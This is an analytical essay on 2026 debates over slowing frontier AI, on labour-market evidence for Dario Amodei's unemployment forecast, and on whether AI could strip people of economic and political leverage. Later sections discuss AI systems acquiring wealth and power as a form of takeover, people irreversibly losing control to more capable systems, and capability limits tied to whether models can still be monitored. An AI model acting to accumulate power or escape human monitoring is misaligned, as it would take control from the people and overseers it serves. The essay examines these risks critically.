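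He still regards a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

The proposals may have a better chance in 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so the White House might not welcome even a bill that passed.

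### How Altman and Hassabis responded

Altman began talking about slowing down before Amodei's September essay. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its training, and he said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. But in Congress he told reporters that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration", according to posts reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. He was open to mandatory testing before release, as long as it was the right version, but did not want to discuss specific bills.

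Days before Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international ways to decide when AI development should slow or stop. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that OpenAI also agreed to admit embedded evaluators. Altman said progress would still be rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety checks and monitoring have significant costs. By December, he was going further, calling for governments to limit how intelligent AI could become relative to people.

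Hassabis said the details of Amodei's plan needed work, but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". Hassabis had himself proposed a standards body in July, which would concentrate on national security risks. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes it as funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, with voluntary reviews that could eventually become binding. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US stockbrokers, and thought it would need industry money to attract good staff and pay for computing. That is probably true, but the body would then depend financially on the companies it reviews.

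Other executives disagreed with all three men. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws".

### Would slower progress preserve leverage?

Most of the argument for slowing down is about losing control of AI or people misusing it. Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks at the start of the September essay, but neither of the reasons that changed his mind concerns jobs. None of the three steps or the five principles is meant to protect them. In June he wanted the government to be able to block a model for only four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that made the others worse. Job loss would not be grounds for blocking a model,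 even one that could do every office job in the country.

He also argues more broadly that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and needs time to deliberate. Anthropic made a similar point in a post endorsing the July statement, saying it wanted to slow development "so society can prepare" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). This could include preparing for job losses, although Amodei develops the technical case in much more detail.

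Slower progress would only delay the loss of people's economic leverage. If AI would otherwise replace most workers in six years and a slowdown added two, people would have leverage for eight years. They might use the extra time to obtain protections that outlasted their leverage. A government that still needed its citizens' taxes and work would have stronger reasons to pass the ban on domestic autonomous weapons, or to give the public a large stake in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that such protections could survive once nobody needed the people who had won them, but people would at least have those protections to defend.

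A year or two might not be enough. Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, so the extra time could run out before it passed one major law. To use the time well, politicians would also have to see the loss of leverage as something to prepare for.

If frontier AI development slowed, employers could still replace staff with existing models, and unemployment might rise almost as fast as before for some time. But people as a whole lose their leverage only when AI can replace them in nearly all kinds of work, which would probably require much better models than today's. A slowdown could therefore postpone the point at which governments might no longer need most of the population, even if it did little for the first people to lose their jobs.

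Pacing therefore only delays the loss, and Amodei said in January that his five economic defences would likewise buy time. Preventing the loss altogether would require a law that reserved some important roles for people however good AI became. His proposed ban on domestic autonomous weapons would do this for the use of force, but he proposes nothing similar for the rest of the economy.

### Who should set the pace?

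An authority that can slow AI also gains power, and several critics do not want the companies to have that power. Dave Karpf, a scholar who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, believes Amodei is sincere but argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. He points out that Amodei's worries led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's share offering.

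In his longer article for Tech Policy Press, Karpf focuses on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors can draw on the government's power to punish. Evaluators whom a company invites in can do little if it ignores them. Karpf also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would have good reason to apply for a job at Anthropic and to avoid annoying the company. If the AI industry's funders paid evaluators as much as Anthropic's staff, the evaluators would hardly be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed.

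Karpf is right about the voluntary scheme. He is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In September Amodei called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and in November he outlined a law that would do this. Karpf also objects that Amodei wants the government to require the kind of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and this objection holds up better. Such rules would cost Anthropic less than its rivals. They could still be good rules, but legislators would have to check them against advice from people with no commercial interest in them.

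Felstead thinks antitrust law might prevent laboratories from agreeing to pause. The law restricts deals between competitors because companies can use them to raise prices or shut out new firms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and set out another way to hold safety talks. Their suspicion is understandable, since a joint slowdown would also spare the leading companies some of the cost of competing. But if each laboratory has to slow down alone, the most cautious one may lose its customers to the others.

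Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported deliberate pacing but said a handful of organisations must not control it. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Altman's promise of democratic processes lacks such a mechanism. The assembly would give ordinary people a say even if their work had lost its value. But an assembly independent of governments would have no police or courts of its own, so states and companies would have to agree to obey it.

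### Money, lobbying and the share offering

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away much of their wealth. Amodei wrote in January that staff had also promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match their gifts. Keeping these promises would be strong evidence that the founders' motives are not only financial. Anthropic has also promised to cover increases in electricity prices caused by its data centres, and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on model testing and job displacement.

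OpenAI and Anthropic both have links to election spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future in a personal capacity. The super PAC began in August 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

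Anthropic's donation fits the policies Amodei argues for, but it is in tension with his January essay, which said that AI companies should stay out of the growing alliance between wealth and politics and that Anthropic tried to be "a policy actor and not a political one". Anthropic made the donation the following month. It could reply that it had to oppose a much richer group that wanted weaker rules. That may be true, but the donation also shows how competition can draw a company into politics even when its chief executive dislikes the result.

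The share offering created a similar conflict over labour. Anthropic described a $30 trillion market to investors, which is half of the $60 trillion a year at which Amodei valued all labour in January. AI might create some of this market by doing things nobody does today, but a company seems unlikely to approach that figure without doing a great deal of work that people are now paid for. Shareholders will want Anthropic to sell to customers who cut staff as well as to those who do more with the staff they have.

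Anthropic's stock rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. Investors may have thought that caution would help the company in the long run, that the new rules would hurt its rivals more than Anthropic, or that the delay was too short to matter. One morning's trading is no evidence that shareholders would punish modest restraint, and little evidence of how they would react to a slowdown of a year or two.

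Critics of OpenAI have mainly accused it of discussing distant reforms while resisting rules now. Fortune reported this charge of "regulatory nihilism" when OpenAI published its industrial policy in April. The best-known example came from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigned for SB 53, California's AI safety law. In October 2025 he said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about the bill. He accused the company of using its lawsuit against Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group.

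OpenAI could reasonably ask whether its opponent in a lawsuit was paying for a campaign against it, but that does not explain why it needed a campaigner's messages about a safety bill. Anthropic, by contrast, supported SB 53. OpenAI's position had changed by September 2026, when Lehane backed mandatory national safety requirements and promised continued support for state laws that strengthen AI safety. "Nihilism" no longer describes OpenAI's stated position, though its critics can reasonably wait to see which bills it supports.

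In *When Power Writes the Rules*, the blogger deepbitcheesebrew credits Amodei with candour in the June essay, including his admission that rules of little value could take up 95% of a company's compliance work. But the blogger argues that this candour makes his omissions more conspicuous. For example, the essay leaves out economic leverage, which Amodei had called the foundation of democracy five months earlier.

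Amodei tells people who suspect his motives that he has a duty to be open about the risks. He rejects the view, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing", and says people worry because the dangers are real. But he thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic fears, and in January he dismissed bans on them as a solution to the wrong problem. Yet refusing permission for a data centre is one of the few ways a town can withhold something AI companies need.

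## Whether the forecast job losses have appeared

Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10–20% and half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear in one to five years. If those years are counted from May 2025, the period runs from mid-2026 to mid-2030. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but a low figure so early in that period doesn't refute his warning.

Altman and Hassabis made fewer claims that can be checked. Altman named no unemployment rate. Hassabis forecast that AI would begin to affect junior jobs during 2026, and this is the only forecast whose date has almost passed.

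### The official figures

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 7.1 million Americans were unemployed in October, out of a labour force of 170.7 million. The unemployment rate had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March, slightly below the 4.4% the bureau reported for December 2025. Among graduates aged 25 and over, it was 2.6%. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs in a year. The information sector, which includes software and media companies, lost about 33,000 jobs between August and October.

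November looked worse, with a loss of 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000, and most of these are not the office jobs Amodei had in mind. The Bureau treats only monthly changes of about 122,000 or more as statistically significant, so a loss of 6,000 cannot be distinguished from no change.

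Unemployment fell in November because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. This could hide job losses, but if all of the million had wanted jobs and been counted as unemployed, the rate would still have been only about 4.6%. There are also ordinary reasons for the labour force to shrink. A year earlier, OPB's *The U.S. added just 64,000 jobs in November* (2025) pointed to retiring baby boomers and the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration.

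For unemployment to reach 10% by mid-2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month for three and a half years. Unemployment rose faster than that after the 2008 financial crisis, so Amodei's forecast could still come true.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of damage so far is among people aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its August 2026 version covers a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Software development is among the most exposed, and cleaning and manual labour are among the least.

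They compare young workers in the two most exposed groups with young workers in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they started with. They actually had 89, which leaves a shortfall of

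1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%.

The 19% is therefore a gap between two groups, and jobs actually fell by 11%. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10% among those aged 35 to 49. A general slump in those occupations is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have hurt older workers too.

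AI's effect on jobs also seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand a task over or work on it together with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but not in the same way where they mostly worked with Claude. This is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause, since there is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would affect the two groups of occupations so differently.

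If the gap kept widening at the same pace, it would reach about 36% by mid-2030. Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear therefore requires the trend to speed up. He expects AI to improve faster, but the payroll figures so far show a fairly steady decline.

### Why total employment has barely moved

Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022. The losses fall on people who would otherwise have been hired. A graduate who can't get a consulting job may stay at university or work in a café, and so never be counted as unemployed.

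The overall losses are also small. The exposed occupations provided about 57% of this age group's jobs in 2022, so the 11% fall alone would have cut the group's employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset about four percentage points of that, so the group's total employment fell by 1.9%. Since people aged 22 to 25 hold fewer than a tenth of all jobs in the sample, that decline lowered overall employment by less than 0.2%. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% over the same period.

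By the same arithmetic, Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs could come true without his forecast for unemployment. Young people in exposed occupations held fewer than 6% of the jobs in the sample. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by less than three percentage points, from 4% to below 7%. This is a rough estimate because some people in entry-level jobs are older than 25. But for unemployment to reach 10%, AI would probably have to displace many experienced workers too, and the payroll study shows no sign of that yet.

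Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

### What Anthropic's own economists found

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports McCrory's main evidence. Unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among people in less exposed jobs. There were also about as many job openings as unemployed people.

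Earlier in the year, McCrory had helped develop the measure of exposure used in such comparisons. Most researchers ask which tasks AI could do in theory. Anthropic's economists also consider whether people use Claude for those tasks at work. They give full weight to automated uses and half weight to those where Claude assists a person. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and mechanics, had none.

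The economists then used a government household survey to compare unemployment rates for the most exposed quarter of workers and for workers with no exposure. The gap had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out. They estimated that they could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so they would have noticed a severe white-collar recession but could have missed a mild one.

They did find a possible effect on the young. People aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers. This agrees with the payroll study, and in June Anthropic cited evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in exposed occupations. McCrory's statement is compatible with both findings if "significant" refers to the labour market as a whole.

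The headline's claim that Amodei "was wrong" came too early, since the period he named had begun only two months before. McCrory himself forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027. That date is within the period Amodei named, so Amodei could still be right if the losses came later in that period.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and "AI washing"

Firms had several other reasons to hire fewer young people after 2022. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates make expansion more expensive. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note from February 2026, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept that rates affect employment overall but doubt that higher rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

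They tested this by comparing young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. The researchers measured sensitivity from interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so the adjustment may not capture how office work responded in 2022.

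Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. Leaving out computing occupations barely changed the result, and leaving out technology firms changed it only a little. But exposed occupations in general did unusually well during the pandemic. By mid-2020 young people's employment in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

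Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference fell to nine. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was eight points and no longer statistically significant. Schools and universities taught badly during the pandemic, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's real effect. The researchers cannot separate these explanations with their data, because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has many graduates to compare.

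The effect also looks much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a difference that could be due to chance. Results from the two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where most people would expect AI to matter first, and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample contains too many large firms, and some of the missing jobs may have moved to smaller ones. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early signs and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

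Companies' own explanations are even less reliable. Altman complained in March 2026 that almost every company blamed its layoffs on AI. Lichtenberg notes that Altman had earlier called this "AI washing". Companies have a reason to blame AI, since investors may prefer to hear that AI has made a company efficient than that it hired too many people or that its sales are falling. Altman has an interest in the question too, because layoffs blamed on AI make his industry unpopular.

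Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI could overstate the job losses it has caused, because some of those claims may be false. It could also understate them, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates makes no announcement, and most of the decline in the payroll data came about this way.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models what AI might do to the US economy by 2030. The paper divides workers into those in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else. In the model, AI takes over some cognitive tasks and makes people faster at others. Displaced workers then look for jobs, mostly outside cognitive work, and unemployment rises if they lose jobs faster than other employers can hire them.

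| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
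| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei warned of. It assumes that AI replaces people in 90% of the work it affects and that no new cognitive tasks appear for them. The economists give no probabilities, so Anthropic has not endorsed its chief executive's forecast by including this case. Some of the outside economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

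The unemployment rate would barely reflect AI's effects in the substantial scenario. AI would matter more than the internet did, but unemployment would be 4.6%, just above its actual level in December 2025. About 2.5% of all workers would lose their place in cognitive work by 2030, but most would have found other jobs by then, and 0.7% of workers would still need to move to other work. The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the typical answers implied an outcome close to this scenario.

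The model probably understates some of the dangers. It leaves out robots, so in it nurses and electricians stay in demand and their wages rise as AI makes the rest of the economy more productive. Amodei doubts that physical work would stay safe for long. The model also leaves out the possibility that unemployed people would spend less and so put others out of work. However, some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

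Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the economy in late 2026 is consistent with any of them, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities and use were growing.

### Have the leaders changed their forecasts?

Amodei's 10–20% is still the only unemployment figure any of the three has given. His wording was milder in mid-2026, but he gave no new figure. According to EconoTimes, he said in December that employment risks could affect how fast companies deploy AI in the United States.

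Altman revised his view most clearly, calling a general collapse in employment unlikely and admitting that he had expected faster disruption. Hassabis shortened his timeline for AGI but did not say what this meant for jobs. His forecast for 2026 has been reasonably accurate, since hiring of young people in exposed occupations was still weakening in June. But that decline began years before he spoke, so its continuation was easy to predict.

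### What would count for or against Amodei

Amodei warned of what AI "could" do, so no outcome would prove him wrong, but it is still fair to ask whether events are moving towards his numbers. The table's unemployment comparisons use the household survey, and its figures for young workers come from the ADP records. If the gap in the ADP records kept widening at its recent pace, it would be about 30% at the end of 2028.

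| By | Evidence for the forecast | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Unemployment rises at least one percentage point more in the most exposed occupations than in others | No such difference, as McCrory expects |
| End of 2028 | The gap for young workers is well above 30%, and a similar gap has opened among experienced workers | The gap is 30% or less, and experienced workers are unaffected |
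| Mid-2030 | Unemployment is 10% or more, mainly because of losses in exposed occupations, and about half of entry-level office jobs have gone | Unemployment is still near 5%, and most entry-level office jobs remain |

The results for 2027 and 2028 could make Amodei's forecast more or less likely but could not settle it, because he thinks progress may be sudden. Even unemployment of 10% in 2030 would not be enough to prove him right, since the United States reached that rate in October 2009 after a financial crisis that had nothing to do with AI. It would also matter whether accountants and programmers had lost more jobs than cooks and mechanics, who lose jobs in ordinary recessions too.

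The forecast would be harder to judge if unemployment reached 7% and a third of entry-level office jobs disappeared. Amodei would have been wrong about the numbers but right that AI could do serious and unusual damage to the labour market. There is also no official count of "entry-level white-collar jobs", so people could dispute that part of the forecast even in 2030.

### Jobs and political influence

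None of these figures directly measures economic leverage. Suppose a company employs 50 people in customer support and has an AI system that could take over their work tomorrow. They would gain little by going on strike, but the unemployment rate would not change until the company dismissed them, which might be years after they lost their leverage.

High unemployment doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost political influence. In 2009 one American worker in ten was unemployed, but the economy still depended on the rest, and politicians had good reason to worry about both groups. Amodei's argument about democracy concerns an economy that no longer depends on most people.

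The labour share is a somewhat better guide. In the substantial scenario it falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as in the four decades after 1980, while unemployment rises by less than one point. A government that watched only unemployment would miss most of that change. But the labour share measures only income, and Korinek and colleagues leave politics out of their model, so they cannot say whether a government would listen less to its workers if their share of income fell from 60% to 45%.

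## How far the essays describe structural disempowerment

Of the three leaders, only Amodei has directly answered the political question of whether a government would listen less to people whose work mattered less. The table applies the six tests based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument. "Stated" means that the leader makes the claim himself, however briefly or cautiously. "Touched on" means that he makes part of it or a closely related claim. Company papers count only if a chief executive signed them.

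| Test | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI lastingly replaces most human work | Stated: AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" | Touched on: AI and robots take over much of today's work, but people find new jobs | Touched on: new jobs appear before AGI, and what follows is "uncharted territory" |
| 2. People lose economic leverage | Stated: AI could remove the economy's need for the population | Touched on: workers lose ground to capital if they cannot "outwork a GPU", but he does not discuss governments' need for them | Absent: he discusses sharing wealth, without mentioning bargaining power |
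| 3. Political influence falls as a result | Stated: the "implicit social contract of democracy" may fail | Touched on: a few companies could hold the power, but he does not trace this to people's work losing its value | Absent: he doubts that institutions can share the wealth, but does not link this to people's influence |
| 4. Culture and everyday decisions pass to AI | Touched on: AI could leave people "puppeted" in daily life | Stated: young people, a chief executive and a president all come to defer to AI | Absent: he asks what will give people purpose, but not who will make the decisions |
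| 5. The losses reinforce one another without a villain | Touched on: ordinary business can do harm, and companies and government come to need each other | Touched on: sensible choices add up to a loss of control "without a drop of malevolence from anyone" | Absent |
| 6. The change is hard to reverse, and income is no cure | Touched on: extreme inequality may be hard to undo, and people need more than money | Touched on: people may be unable to recover control, but he does not ask whether income is enough | Touched on: purpose may be a harder problem than money, but he does not discuss reversal |

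Amodei states three of the six claims, Altman one and Hassabis none. A claim counts as "stated" even if it gets only one sentence, so a high score doesn't mean that a writer covers the subject in depth. Amodei's entry for political influence is based on a single paragraph from January 2026, and he did not repeat the point in his June essay. Hassabis scores low partly because he has written so little on the subject. He also leaves open what happens to work after AGI, which gives him little reason to describe the political effects.

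Between them, Amodei and Altman cover the first four claims. Amodei's point about leverage and Altman's about advice that nobody can understand together come close to Kulveit and colleagues' case, but neither man has combined the two arguments.

### Do the losses feed one another?

None of the three describes losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforcing one another. Amodei comes closest. He thinks great wealth can buy policy and that the US government needs AI spending to keep the economy growing, so in his account companies and the state influence each other. But he discusses culture separately, as one of several "indirect effects".

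The missing connection might work like this. A company replaces most of its staff and spends some of the savings on lobbying against taxes on AI. The government depends on AI companies for a growing part of its revenue, so it listens. Voters who might object get their news and advice from assistants that the same companies run, and fewer of them have colleagues or a union to organise with. The company gets a lower tax and has more to spend on its next lobbying campaign.

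Altman is ambivalent about the competition that would drive such a process. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, praises competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent concentrated power. They also want AI laboratories to agree on common limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They recognise that competition can push a laboratory to take risks, but they do not extend the point to employers who replace staff because rivals have.

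Amodei wrote that even without any attack, a "country of geniuses" in a data centre might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth just by taking part peacefully in the world economy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that such participation would amount to a takeover. He worries less about a few people becoming too rich than about AI systems acquiring wealth, and with it power and influence.

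Although the law does not let software own property, an owner who lets an AI system run a company and cannot judge its decisions has mainly legal control over the company. The billionaires in Amodei's scenario could therefore lose influence too, though later than everyone else. This might happen as it did in Altman's chess story, where human partners ended up making the programs play worse.

### Harm that people agree to

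Amodei's warning about "nominally consensual transactions" comes close to describing structural disempowerment. His "puppeted" people have agreed to follow the advice they receive, and nobody needs to have intended the result. But he describes the harm only in their private lives. These people also vote, serve on juries and work in government offices. If an assistant tells them what to say to their families, they will probably also ask it about a tax bill. A country could then hold free elections in which few voters had formed their own views.

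*The Adolescence is Already Here*, a university teacher's reply to Amodei, describes this kind of dependence as already visible. The teacher's students hand their thinking to AI before they have struggled with an idea, and many freeze when they have to think alone. The teacher's husband began using AI for dull administrative work and came to rely on it whenever he felt unsure. The teacher admits that these observations come from one classroom and one family. They also include a case where AI helped someone become more capable. The teacher's father, who is in his seventies, had avoided online shopping for decades, but learned to do it when ChatGPT guided him through buying a lamp.

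The teacher responded by replacing written assignments with video reflections and recorded conversations. A teacher can slow students down this way because the classroom has no competitor, but a law firm that made its staff think unaided would have to explain the extra hours to its clients.

Altman's scenario, in which AI gives advice that nobody can check, also comes close to describing structural disempowerment. It covers decisions in government and business, which Amodei's mostly does not, but it does not address whether society still needs people's work. In November 2026 the possibility became the subject of a public dispute. Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought very advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing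 human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". At a New York Times conference that month, Altman had called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

Both men therefore reject the outcome. But Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a particular task, such as designing a drug or writing software. This distinction may be hard to maintain because much of governing consists of tasks. A ministry estimates what a benefit will cost, drafts the rules, answers complaints and recommends changes. If AI does all of this and the minister signs the result, nobody has decided to let AI govern, but the minister may still be like the president Altman imagined, who could not improve on advice he did not understand.

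Castro reports that Amodei conceded in November that companies might need to slow or stop using AI where automation threatened severe disruption to jobs. His June proposals for blocking models had not covered job losses.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) objects that a democratic process would start by asking whether people want AI that can replace their labour. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine democratic governments overseeing the technology jointly, but said this would be "the work of years". In January he estimated that powerful AI could be only one or two years away. Lovely concludes that Amodei treats democratic involvement as something nice to have eventually. That is too harsh, since Amodei has asked for binding government powers over dangerous models, although those powers would not let the public refuse a safe one.

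### Could people recover their influence?

Altman has spoken most clearly about an irreversible loss of control. In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he describes a future in which people "intentionally or accidentally" give up control to far more capable systems and cannot recover it. He fears that AI systems could become too capable to control, which could happen even if no one lost a job.

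The limits he proposed with Brockman at the end of November address this fear. Laboratories could pass each level of capability only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did. He and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Even if a limit were well enforced, AI that people could monitor might still do most of their work.

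Amodei wrote in June that an economy stuck in extreme inequality might be "potentially very hard to unstick". He did not say why, but his argument from January implies that people who wanted to change the economy would have lost the leverage to force a change. He also warned in June of "potentially permanent" repression, though that danger requires a government that sets out to repress people.

### Why a payment may not give people leverage

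Amodei wants to share AI's wealth, and Altman wants to share access to AI. The main dispute is whether sharing income or ownership could preserve people's political influence after their work had lost its value. thezvi thinks it could not, though he accepts that there will be enough wealth for everyone to live in abundance if people stay alive and in control. He says economic leverage will disappear and adds, "I don't see any distribution of wealth changing that inevitability."

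The reasoning is easiest to follow from the point of view of a government that cares only about its own interests. Suppose it spends an amount *b* each year on a citizen. If it stops, it loses *w*, the revenue and services that depend on her work, and also pays a political price *p* in lost votes, court cases and protests. It will continue to support her as long as

*b* < *w* + *p*.

If *b* is $20,000 and *w* is $25,000, even a dictator who doesn't fear voters has a reason to keep her healthy and educated. Once AI does her job, *w* falls to zero, and the government's reason to support her depends entirely on *p*. A benefit that the government could withdraw without losing anything would give her no leverage. Doubling the benefit would make her richer, but it would also double what the government could save by cutting it.

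This supports thezvi on one point, because a payment does nothing to restore *w*. But his short reply leaves out that a government can withdraw a benefit without political consequences only if *p* is zero too. In a working democracy, a party that cut everyone's income would expect to lose the next election. Money can also raise *p* a little, because people who are not desperate have more time to organise and can afford lawyers. Both sides can agree that people's work will lose its value and still disagree about whether votes and courts would remain effective afterwards.

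Owning shares is probably safer than receiving a payment. A government can reduce a benefit in its annual budget, but it has to override property law to take people's shares. Seizing small shareholdings would also frighten large investors, whose cooperation the government might still need. Small owners would therefore have some protection as long as the law treated all shares alike, though a special tax on small holdings could remove much of it.

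Shares may also carry votes, which could let citizens influence an AI company without working for it. If a government fund holds the shares, its managers vote on citizens' behalf, and the government gains power over the companies while citizens get a dividend. If citizens hold the shares themselves, they vote directly, but some will sell when they need money.

### Is AI wealth like oil wealth?

Drago and Laine (2025) make the pessimists' case most fully in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. Countries that live on oil or minerals depend less on their people for income and often neglect them, a pattern economists call the resource curse. AI could have the same effect everywhere, because it also needs a great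 deal of capital, belongs to a few owners and earns money without most of the population.

They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs human soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them too. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools if educated adults no longer brought in revenue.

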